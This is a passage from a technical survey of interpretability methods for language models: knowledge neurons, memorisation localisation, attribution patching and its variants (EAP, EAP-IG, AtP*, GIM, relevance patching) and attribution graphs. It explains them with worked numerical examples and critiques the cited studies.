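While pruning scores rank components by their importance to a whole task, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used integrated gradients to look for neurons tied to single facts. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and took the probability of the correct answer as the metric. They computed each neuron's score by raising its activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps. For each prompt, they kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. Of these, they kept only the ones that recurred across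 most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. They adjusted the required share of prompts until each relation had two to five neurons on average.

The data covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations, such as capital or place of birth. The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Dai and colleagues also tested neurons chosen by activation alone. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%.

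The zeroing result partly follows from the method. As written, the formula scales one neuron at a time, so by completeness the exact score equals the fall in probability from zeroing that neuron. Computing scores separately for all 36,864 neurons would take about 6.6 million gradient evaluations for nine prompts. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds, so they presumably scaled many neurons together. Each score would then be a share of those neurons' joint effect, but both the selection and the test would still depend on setting activations to zero.

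Other tests were more independent. On text from the web, the selected neurons had an average activation of 0.485 for passages that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 for passages chosen only for mentioning the first. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the vectors that about four neurons write to the residual stream. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time. It never did when they edited the same number of random neurons. This shows that the selected neurons can influence the answer, but about two-thirds of the edits failed.

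Later work has weakened the idea that these neurons store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) used the same approach to locate neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "that" and "those". It also found that edits to facts often failed to carry over to synonyms or to the reverse form of a symmetric relation. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) argues that the neurons linked to a fact also depend on how the question is asked. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) favours learned features over neurons as the units of analysis.

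More recent studies also check gradient scores against interventions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, compares gradient scores for whole MLP outputs with the results of disabling groups of MLPs.

### Memorised text

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model involved in reciting its training data. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers, using 13,450 passages of 100 tokens each. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue with its most likely token at each step. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages, which formed the memorised set. They compared these with 12,422 passages where the model matched at most ten tokens before its first mistake.

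Stoehr and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and scored each weight matrix by its largest absolute entry. Gradients for memorised passages were smaller overall, as expected when the model already predicts the next token confidently, but more concentrated in the lower layers. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out. This head attended mainly to rare tokens, and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency. Rare tokens also mattered in a separate test, where replacing the word "email" in one passage with a random token cut the number of correctly recited tokens by 45.

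The value matrix also ranked highest for a second objective, which combined raising the loss on memorised passages with keeping the model's output on other passages unchanged. But this objective preserves the output by penalising KL divergence from the original model, and the penalty's gradient is zero until the weights change. The second ranking therefore largely repeats the first and adds little independent evidence. Both rankings also depend on how the weights are scaled. Halving the head's value weights and doubling its output weights would double the gradient at the value matrix without changing the model's output.

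Stoehr and colleagues also trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients under the second objective. Ten training steps removed more memorised text, and disturbed other passages less, than training all the weights. Training a random 0.1% did not work. However, their optimiser initially moves each weight by a similar amount, so weights with larger gradients should change the objective faster wherever the memory is stored. The result therefore shows that changing these weights is an effective way to remove the text, but not that they store it. Activation patching pointed to other components. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also questions relying on locations found before training, since more training can change which components matter.

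Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared localisation methods on two benchmarks. In the INJ benchmark, they inserted new information by training only a small, known set of weights, then checked whether each method could find those weights. In the DEL benchmark, they started with text the model had already memorised, removed the neurons each method selected, and measured how much of the text the model forgot. Their code covers models from GPT-2 to Pythia 6.9B.

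The INJ benchmark has a known answer, but models may store information differently when training can change all their weights. The DEL benchmark uses naturally memorised text but has no known answer. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), methods adapted from pruning did well in this comparison, but removing the selected neurons often made the model forget other memorised text. Some of these methods train a mask that switches many neurons off together, so they can account for redundancy that a gradient in the intact model misses.

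*Guess or Recall?* (2025) examined attention in Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters and found that the models guess a significant share of the text that exact-match tests count as memorised. Some of the 442 passages from GPT-Neo may also be guesses, especially the boilerplate and web code.

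## Attribution patching: estimating many interventions from one backward pass

Multiplying a component's gradient by its activation estimates the effect of removing it. Attribution patching instead multiplies the gradient by the difference in activations between two prompts, to estimate the results of activation patching for every component at once. Nanda developed it during an unfinished project at Anthropic and presents it as a way to generate hypotheses to test more rigorously.

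### From a swap to a slope

Activation patching replaces a component's base-run activation a with its source-run activation, a + δ. The effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a)

Adding only a fraction t of the patch shift δ makes the swap partial. At t = 0 the model is in its normal base run, and at t = 1 the swap is complete. Activation patching measures the total change in M from t = 0 to t = 1. Attribution patching estimates this change from M's rate of change at t = 0, which is ∇M·δ by the chain rule, and assumes this rate stays constant up to t = 1.

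For one pair of prompts, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, save its activations and compute M.
3. Run a backward pass from M and save the gradient at each activation.
4. For each component, subtract the base-run activation from the source-run activation, multiply the difference by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

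Suppose a head outputs (1, 2) in the base run and (3, 1) in the source run, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The patch shift is (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1.2. The subtraction only works if positions match, so researchers usually choose prompts with the same number of tokens and the altered word in the same place.

### Swapping the base and source runs

Either prompt can be the base. Swapping them reverses the sign of δ. If M were linear in the activations, this would reverse the sign of each score and leave the ranking by size unchanged. In a real model, the gradient also changes because it is computed from a different run.

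This can change the ranking even when real patching gives the same one in both directions. Take

M = 3a − a² + 1.5b

where a and b are both 0 on one prompt and 1 on the other. Patching a changes M by 2 in either direction, and patching b changes it by 1.5. But the slope for a is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, while the slope for b is always 1.5. With the first prompt as the base, attribution patching gives a the larger score, 3 against 1.5. With the second as the base, b comes first, with 1.5 against 1.

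When components interact, as in the earlier A × B example, the results of real patching also depend on its direction. Nanda distinguishes between patching normal activations into an altered prompt, which finds components sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching altered activations into a normal prompt, which finds components necessary for it. Nanda's main examples take the gradient on the altered prompt, while Syed and colleagues take it on the normal one, so the two approaches can rank components differently on the same pair of prompts.

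### The cost

Testing all 1,024 attention heads of a model on 100 pairs of prompts with activation patching takes 102,400 patched forward passes, in addition to the unpatched runs. Attribution patching takes 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 400 forward passes, or about 256 times fewer.

The saving grows with the number of units. Testing each head separately at each of 100 positions would take more than 10 million patched passes, but attribution patching would still need the same 300. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving for this kind of test on GPT-2 XL, but concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then test individual positions only for the heads that matter.

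Researchers can also use the estimates to choose which components to test with activation patching. Patching the 20 highest-scoring heads on all 100 pairs would add 2,000 forward passes, far fewer than patching all 1,024 heads would require. At this stage, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because activation patching will expose the false alarm. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies this approach to models that turn images and written instructions into robot actions. It finds candidate layers with attribution patching, then retests them with activation patching because the estimates can be too high or too low.

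### Where the estimates were good and bad

Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They matched well for queries, keys, values, attention patterns and the outputs of individual heads, whole attention layers and MLP layers after the first, but badly for the first MLP layer and the residual stream.

Normalisation explains much of the error in gradient estimates for patching the residual stream. Suppose the stream has two entries, the model divides it by its length, and M is the second entry of the result minus the first. If the stream is (10, 0) in the base run and (0, 10) in the source run, patching moves M from −1 to 1, a change of 2. The gradient estimate is only 1. At (10, 0), reducing the first entry slightly has no effect on M because normalisation cancels the reduction, so the estimate includes only the change in the second entry.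 If the patch moves the stream only a tenth as far, the estimate is much closer, at 0.10 compared with a true change of about 0.117. Patching a single head usually changes only a small part of the stream, while patching the whole stream can change all of it.

Nanda expected estimates for the residual stream to be almost perfect near the last layer, where little computation remains, but normalisation made them poor there too. Treating the normalisation divisor as a constant would avoid this, provided the model does not use normalisation as part of the computation under study.

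The first MLP layer in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Nanda suspects that points on a straight line between two tokens' representations have little meaning for later layers, because the model only ever receives whole tokens. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoder features. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but its estimates were too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. This makes it less likely that Nanda's result is specific to one model.

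Nanda also guesses that the method works best near the end of a circuit and when heads mainly move information between positions, and worst when several MLP layers depend on one another. These predictions come from the mathematics and have only limited data to support them. The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. In one GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error.

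### Connections between components

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, scores the connection from an earlier component u to a later component v with the formula introduced earlier:

score(u → v) = δ_u · ∇_v M

Because v's input is a sum of earlier outputs, patching the connection from u to v shifts that input by exactly δ_u, the change the patch makes to u's output. The gradient at v's input, ∇_v M, is the same for every connection into v, so one backward pass is enough to score them all. These scores add up to the estimated effect of replacing v's whole input.

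In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. They treat each head's query, key and value inputs separately, which gives 445 places that read from the residual stream. Another 157 sources write to it: 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the input embeddings. EAP therefore needs only 157 patch shifts and 445 gradients, which a matrix multiplication combines into scores for all the connections.

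On indirect object identification, Nanda's version recovered several connections that fit the known circuit. For example, a duplicate-token head in layer 3 and the induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, affected an S-inhibition head in layer 8 through its values. That head then affected the name movers through their queries.

Syed and colleagues used the scores to find circuits by keeping the connections with the largest absolute scores. They compared this method with ACDC, an automated method that tests connections with activation patching and removes those whose effect is below a threshold. The tasks were indirect object identification, predicting a later year, and completing Python documentation, and the reference for each was a circuit that other researchers had found by hand.

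As a method keeps more connections, it recovers more of the reference circuit but also includes more outside connections. Syed and colleagues plotted the fraction of the circuit recovered against the fraction of outside connections included, and compared the areas under the curves. EAP had the largest area on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. On indirect object identification, only six connections outside the reference circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. On the documentation task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections worked better than EAP alone.

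EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the documentation task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects (R² = 0.27), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. Together, the R² and the slope imply that the estimated and real effects had almost the same spread, so the main problem was scatter, along with a few large overestimates for connections from the input embeddings. Syed and colleagues concluded from the slope that EAP overstates effects about twofold, but a correlation this weak would produce a shallow slope even if the estimates were the right size on average.

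### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

Hanna and colleagues were concerned about connections whose gradient is near zero in the base run although patching them would change the output. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average taken along a path between the two prompts, borrowing the idea of integrated gradients:

score(u → v) = δ_u · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_v M(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))

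Here e and e′ are the token embeddings of the base and source prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. At each step, the model processes a blend of the two embeddings, and a backward pass gives the gradient at every v. With m = 1, the formula is ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three gave similar results. Because most steps use a blended input, the method also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero in the unmodified base run.

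The path blends the input embeddings, and the model computes its internal activations from each blend. These activations may not move in a straight line, so the scores lack the completeness guarantee of integrated gradients computed directly on an activation. The blended embeddings also do not correspond to real text.

The main test was faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves when all connections outside it carry source-run activations. A score of 1 means that the metric matches the full model's value on the base prompt, and 0 means that it matches the value on the source prompt. For indirect object identification, these values were 3.80 and 0.03, so a circuit with a logit difference of 2.3 would score about 0.6. Hanna and colleagues ran the test on six tasks in GPT-2 small:

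| Task | EAP and EAP-IG | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Both level off at about 0.6 | Quickly exceeds 0.8 |
| Stereotyped pronoun for a profession | Both exceed 0.8 | Better in circuits of up to 500 connections |
| A later year | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Country for a capital | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 | No clear advantage |
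| Subject–verb agreement | EAP fails below 1,000 connections, EAP-IG does not | Avoids EAP's failure |
| Category of an object | EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 at 2,000 connections, EAP about 0.5 | Lower than EAP-IG with KL divergence |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement partly because it gave a low score to a connection essential for the task, the one between the input embeddings and the first MLP layer. Many of the heads it selected had no inputs in the circuit and had to be discarded, which left nothing in the circuits of 100 and 200 connections.

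These results weaken the evidence from overlap with circuits found by hand. For indirect object identification, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of zero. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still lack a connection essential to the task.

EAP-IG's advantage over EAP is also limited. Its scores correlated better with real patching effects, and it was better at finding the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit. But its average error was not consistently smaller, and EAP ranked the full list of connections more accurately.

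A simpler method, which multiplies δ by the average of the gradients from the base and source runs, did almost as well as EAP-IG. In the example M = 3a − a² + 1.5b, the slopes for a are 3 and 1, so their average gives the correct effect of 2. Swapping the base and source prompts doesn't change the size of the estimate. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG beat this method only on subject–verb agreement, so two backward passes may provide most of the benefit of five.

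Hanna and colleagues found the same advantage of EAP-IG over EAP in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, though they did not compare the results with activation patching in those models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both EAP-IG and relevance patching in a large comparison of circuits. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different backward signal and needs only one backward pass.

### Circuits of learned features

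To get circuits that are easier to interpret, Marks and colleagues apply attribution patching to sparse autoencoder features. They write each activation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant vector and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Since this sum equals x exactly, inserting it into the model does not change the output.

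The estimated effect of patching a feature is the change in its strength times the slope of M along its direction, Δfᵢ × (∇M·vᵢ). If a feature's strength rises from 0 to 4 and the slope is 0.3, the estimate is 1.2. The error term has its own score, ∇M·Δε. The feature scores and the error score add up to the estimate for the whole activation, so the total includes whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

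For their main results, Marks and colleagues average gradients over ten steps between the two values of each activation. This corrected much of the underestimation in early layers, but it requires separate runs for successive parts of the network. The extra runs were practical because Pythia-70M is small. They score a connection by multiplying together the change in the earlier feature, the later feature's response to it, and the metric's response to the later feature. They then discard features and connections with small scores.

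They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Measured from layer 2 onward, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. However, the comparison favours features because each error term counts as one unit even though it is a whole vector. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely reduced performance.

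The hand-examined circuit had 86 units and a faithfulness of only 0.21. It included features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, detect the start of the clause after the subject, or promote the matching verb form. These features show one understandable way the model reaches the answer, but the circuit does not account for most of the behaviour.

A practical test gave stronger evidence that the features are useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found the features that affected the classifier and removed those a person judged to be about gender. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and training the classifier further raised it to 93.1%.

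### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid part of the approximation by calculating effects in a modified copy of the model. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network whose sparse features read from the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement matched the original's top prediction on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

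To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference from the original model's activations, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly.

Freezing the attention weights and normalisation divisors makes the direct effects between features linear. If a head gives a word an attention weight of 0.6 and the value there is 5, the word contributes 3. With the weight frozen, raising the value to 7 raises the contribution to 4.2. In the original model, the same change might also raise the weight to 0.8, for a contribution of 5.6. Dividing by a fixed normalisation divisor is also linear, and the transcoder features replace the nonlinear MLPs. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold each feature's input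 must exceed for the feature to become active.

In an attribution graph, the weight of a connection from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is the derivative of t's input with respect to a_s in the frozen model. This is gradient times activation, with the input to t as the metric. Because the direct effects are linear, the weights of all the connections into t add up to its input before the threshold. The method needs only one prompt, so the graph describes everything that contributed to a feature, including whatever a comparison prompt would have cancelled out.

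For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter, and these support a feature for the answer "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of connections. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

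A graph computed with frozen attention doesn't show why the model attended where it did. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

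Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so they hide other steps. On one disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. The graph also omits inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on their being suppressed.

Finally, the replacement model can match the original's activations while computing them differently. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions, which were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. So the weights are exact for the frozen replacement model but are still hypotheses about the original.

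### Uses in larger models

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used attribution patching to choose where to intervene in reasoning models. A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream to encourage a behaviour, such as abandoning one approach and trying another. For each behaviour, Venhoff and colleagues made a candidate vector at every layer by taking the average activation where the behaviour occurred and subtracting the average over the whole dataset. They estimated the effect of adding each vector as ∇M·u, where u is the vector and replaces the patch shift.

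In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the researchers chose layer 12 for all four behaviours. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they chose layer 29 for three behaviours and layer 24 for the fourth. They excluded early layers that had high scores but whose vectors seemed to reflect particular tokens. On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector generally increased that behaviour, and subtracting the vector generally reduced it. These results show that the chosen layers work, but not that they work better than other layers.

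Venhoff and colleagues describe their metric as the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the vector, but the gradient of this divergence is zero in the unmodified run. The published formula would therefore score every layer at zero, so their nonzero scores must come from a somewhat different calculation.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used logit differences, which avoid this problem. They scored every MLP neuron on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks from the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, and 3.0% between tasks from different domains.

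Han and colleagues checked the scores by replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from the altered prompts. Replacing the neurons selected for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, but by only 2.5% in other domains. The selected neurons therefore matter as a group, but the test cannot reveal important neurons that attribution patching ranked too low, because only the selected neurons are replaced.

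## Errors from saturated attention and cancelling paths

Retesting the top-ranked components reveals scores that are too high but misses important components whose scores are too low. Kramár and colleagues traced many of these false negatives in Pythia models to attention weights that barely respond to small changes and to effects that reach the output by different paths and nearly cancel. Their revised method, AtP*, includes a correction for each problem.

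### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each position a score, the dot product of a query and a key, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. With two tokens, the weight w on the first depends only on z, the gap between their scores:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

dw/dz = w(1 − w)

At a gap of 10, the weight is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.000045. Suppose patching a key lowers the first token's score by 20. Using the slope, we estimate that the weight will fall by 20 × 0.000045 = 0.0009. But the gap becomes −10, so the weight actually falls by almost 1. The head now attends to the other token, and the estimate is about 1,100 times too small.

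Gradient estimates can also be too large. When attention is split between two tokens with equal scores, each token's weight is 0.5 and its slope with respect to its own score is 0.25. Lowering one score by 20 therefore gives an estimated change of −5 in that token's weight, although the weight can fall by only 0.5.

AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens after them. The score for a query or key is

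Σₖ (patched wₖ − base wₖ) × ∂M/∂wₖ

where k runs over the positions the head attends to. In the two-token example, suppose the metric's slope is 3 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Ordinary attribution patching predicts a change of −0.003, while AtP* predicts −3. The rest of the model is still approximated by a straight line.

For a query, the recomputation combines the source run's query with the base run's keys. Keys take more work because each key affects attention from its own position and every later one. Redoing every softmax for every key would take computation proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the other weights, since changing one score leaves their proportions the same. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the patch reduces the first to 0.2, the other two split the remaining 0.8 three to one, becoming 0.6 and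 0.2. Correcting all the queries and keys this way takes less computation than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia-12B with a prompt whose answer is Barcelona's country, using Beijing as the comparison. Many of the components that attribution patching had ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed the attention weights, as expected if attention was saturated. The correction accounted for most of AtP*'s improvement on attention components.

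### Cancelling paths

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use its output. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.5, because a later layer partly counteracts the component. Activation patching measures the total effect, +0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a third, giving −2.0, the estimated total is zero and the component wrongly appears to have no effect.

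AtP*'s remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which removes every path through the layer. The score is

(1/(L − 1)) × Σₗ |∇Mₗ·δ|

where L is the number of layers and ∇Mₗ is the gradient with layer l blocked.

Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Blocking layer 8 leaves only the direct effect, so that pass gives 2.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and in the other ten passes the two paths still cancel. Dividing the total by L − 1 = 11 gives a score of about 0.18. This is less than the true effect of 0.5, but the component no longer ranks last. In a model with 36 layers, the same component would score about 0.06. If a component has only a direct effect, every pass except the one that blocks its own layer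 gives the full estimate, so dividing by L − 1 leaves its score unchanged.

To check whether cancellation explained the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratio is 4 in the example above. For the three neurons that GradDrop improved most, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

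GradDrop adds L backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if the software reuses intermediate results, and it takes absolute values, which removes the sign of each effect. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces it without GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention correction when scoring attention components, and ordinary attribution patching when scoring neurons.

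### How much AtP* still misses

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest real effects, including passes spent on wrong candidates. Ordinary attribution patching beat every alternative that relied on real patching, such as patching components in random subsets or fixed groups. AtP* found important components that attribution patching had ranked too low.

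The benefit depends on how complete the list has to be. When the goal was to find 90% of the top components instead of all, the remaining misses mattered much less, and GradDrop's initial computation was harder to justify. The tests measured how well each method ranked components, not whether its estimates were the right size. On indirect object identification, AtP* did notably worse when the researchers patched normal activations into the altered prompt, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

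Because AtP* can still miss components, Kramár and colleagues also devised a way to limit how large a missed effect could be. Each trial patches a random subset of components, where each component has a small chance of inclusion, such as 1%. To estimate a component's effect, they take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit. For example, if the difference is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the component's effect is below about 0.05 with 99.9% confidence. The largest such limit among components outside AtP*'s top 1,024 is the limit for any component AtP* missed.

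This calculation assumes that effects roughly add up when several components are patched at once. It also bounds only the effects of individual components, so it would not reveal a group whose members matter only when they change together.

### Attention that compensates for a change

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that attention heads commonly contain groups of scores that affect the output only when removed together. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first score shifts all the weight to the second position and the output stays at 1, an effect they call attention self-repair. Removing the first two scores together shifts the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0.

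The gradient is zero here even though neither of the first two weights is saturated. If gₖ is the metric's slope with respect to weight k, the slope with respect to score j is

∂M/∂(score j) = wⱼ × Σₖ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In the sum for the first position, the second position contributes nothing because g is the same at both, and the third contributes nothing because its weight is zero.

AtP*'s attention correction would also give zero, which is the right answer for a single patch. Edin and colleagues instead want to measure the effect of changing the interacting scores together. They compare the situation to a firing squad, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, stopping only one of them would not save the prisoner, but concluding that neither was responsible would be misleading.

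Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the model's output unchanged.

GIM computes the softmax gradient at a temperature of 2, which divides the scores by 2 and makes the attention weights more equal. For example, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. If the first two positions are interchangeable, the gradient at the first score is proportional to the product of the first and third weights, which rises from 0.010 to 0.042. The temperature also introduces a factor of ½, so the gradient roughly doubles.

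Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then amplifies what remains. GIM treats the normalisation divisor as a constant so that this compensation does not reduce the component's score.

Suppose an activation X = 3 produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15. Their product is 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient with respect to X is 120, so the usual estimate of this drop is 3 × 120 = 360. The estimate is twice the true value because it counts the effect of X once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient at the product corrects this.

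Halving makes the estimate worse for a small change. If X falls by 0.03, the product falls by 3.58. The ordinary gradient predicts 3.6, and the halved gradient predicts 1.8. Halving is also wrong for a component that affects only the query, since nothing was counted twice. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is a coarse correction.

One measure in the MIB benchmark is the share of the model's performance that a circuit retains, combined across circuit sizes. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that favour the wrong answer. Circuits built from GIM's connection scores averaged 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP.

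On indirect object identification in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model, GIM scored 2.02, while patching each connection separately scored 1.21. On a multiple-choice task, the scores were 2.47 and 0.85. Patching was slightly better only in GPT-2 small, at 2.30 against 2.24. The exact effect of each connection may therefore be a poor guide to building a circuit, since testing a circuit means removing many connections at once. GIM performed about as well as EAP-IG on a second measure, which rewards matching the full model and ignores the signs of the scores, so its main advantage may be in telling helpful connections from harmful ones.

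Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, occurring 65 to 1,200 times on average depending on the model and dataset. But the softer softmax seems to contribute least to GIM's performance. The researchers removed one change at a time, scored the input tokens, and measured how much deleting the top-scoring tokens disrupted the model's answer. For Gemma 2 2B on yes/no questions, the full method scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.53 without the softer softmax, 0.37 without fixed divisors and 0.09 without halving. For Llama 3.2 3B, removing the softer softmax made no difference.

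In their work on curvature, Zhang and Wang compare GIM with real patching of individual components. They argue that AtP* and GIM correct only for nonlinearity close to the patched component.

### Relevance patching, rule by rule

Fixed divisors and halved products come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method developed to explain image classifiers. LRP works backwards from the metric, dividing its value among the inputs to each operation according to their contributions. For y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the output of 7 splits into 4 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. The rules are meant to keep this total constant from layer to layer. Gradient times activation does not keep it constant. It gives the whole residual stream a score of zero just before the final normalisation, and it turned 180 into 360 in the query–key example.

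Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined LRP with attribution patching. LRP gives an activation a the share ρ·a, where the propagation coefficient ρ takes the place of the gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the same coefficient by the patch shift:

score = ρ·δ

It costs the same as attribution patching, and each type of operation has its own rule:

| Operation | Rule | What the backward pass does |
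|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LN-rule | Treats the divisor as a constant |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | Identity-rule | Writes the output as input × factor and treats the factor as a constant |
| Linear layer | 0-rule | Uses the ordinary gradient |
| Multiplicative gate | Half-rule | Halves the gradient |
| Attention | AH-rule | Treats the attention weights as constants |

The activation function SiLU is a useful example:

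SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

At x = 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope is 1.09, because raising x also raises σ. Freezing σ gives a coefficient of 0.88. Multiplying this by x reproduces the output of 1.76, whereas the true slope times x gives 2.18. The better coefficient depends on how far the patch moves x:

| New value of x | True change in output | Estimate from true slope | Estimate with σ frozen |
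|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | +0.109 | +0.109 | +0.088 |
| 1 | −1.03 | −1.09 | −0.88 |
| 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| −2 | −2.00 | −4.36 | −3.52 |

The true slope is more accurate than freezing σ for the first two changes. Freezing σ is exact when the patch sets x to zero, and it has a smaller error than the true slope when x changes sign.

Normalisation involves the same trade-off. In the earlier two-entry example, patching the residual stream from (10, 0) to (0, 10) changed the metric by 2, but the gradient estimate was 1. Fixing the divisor at 10 gives the correct estimate of 2. If the patch moves the stream only a tenth as far, the true change is 0.117, and the ordinary estimate of 0.10 is closer than the fixed-divisor estimate of 0.20.

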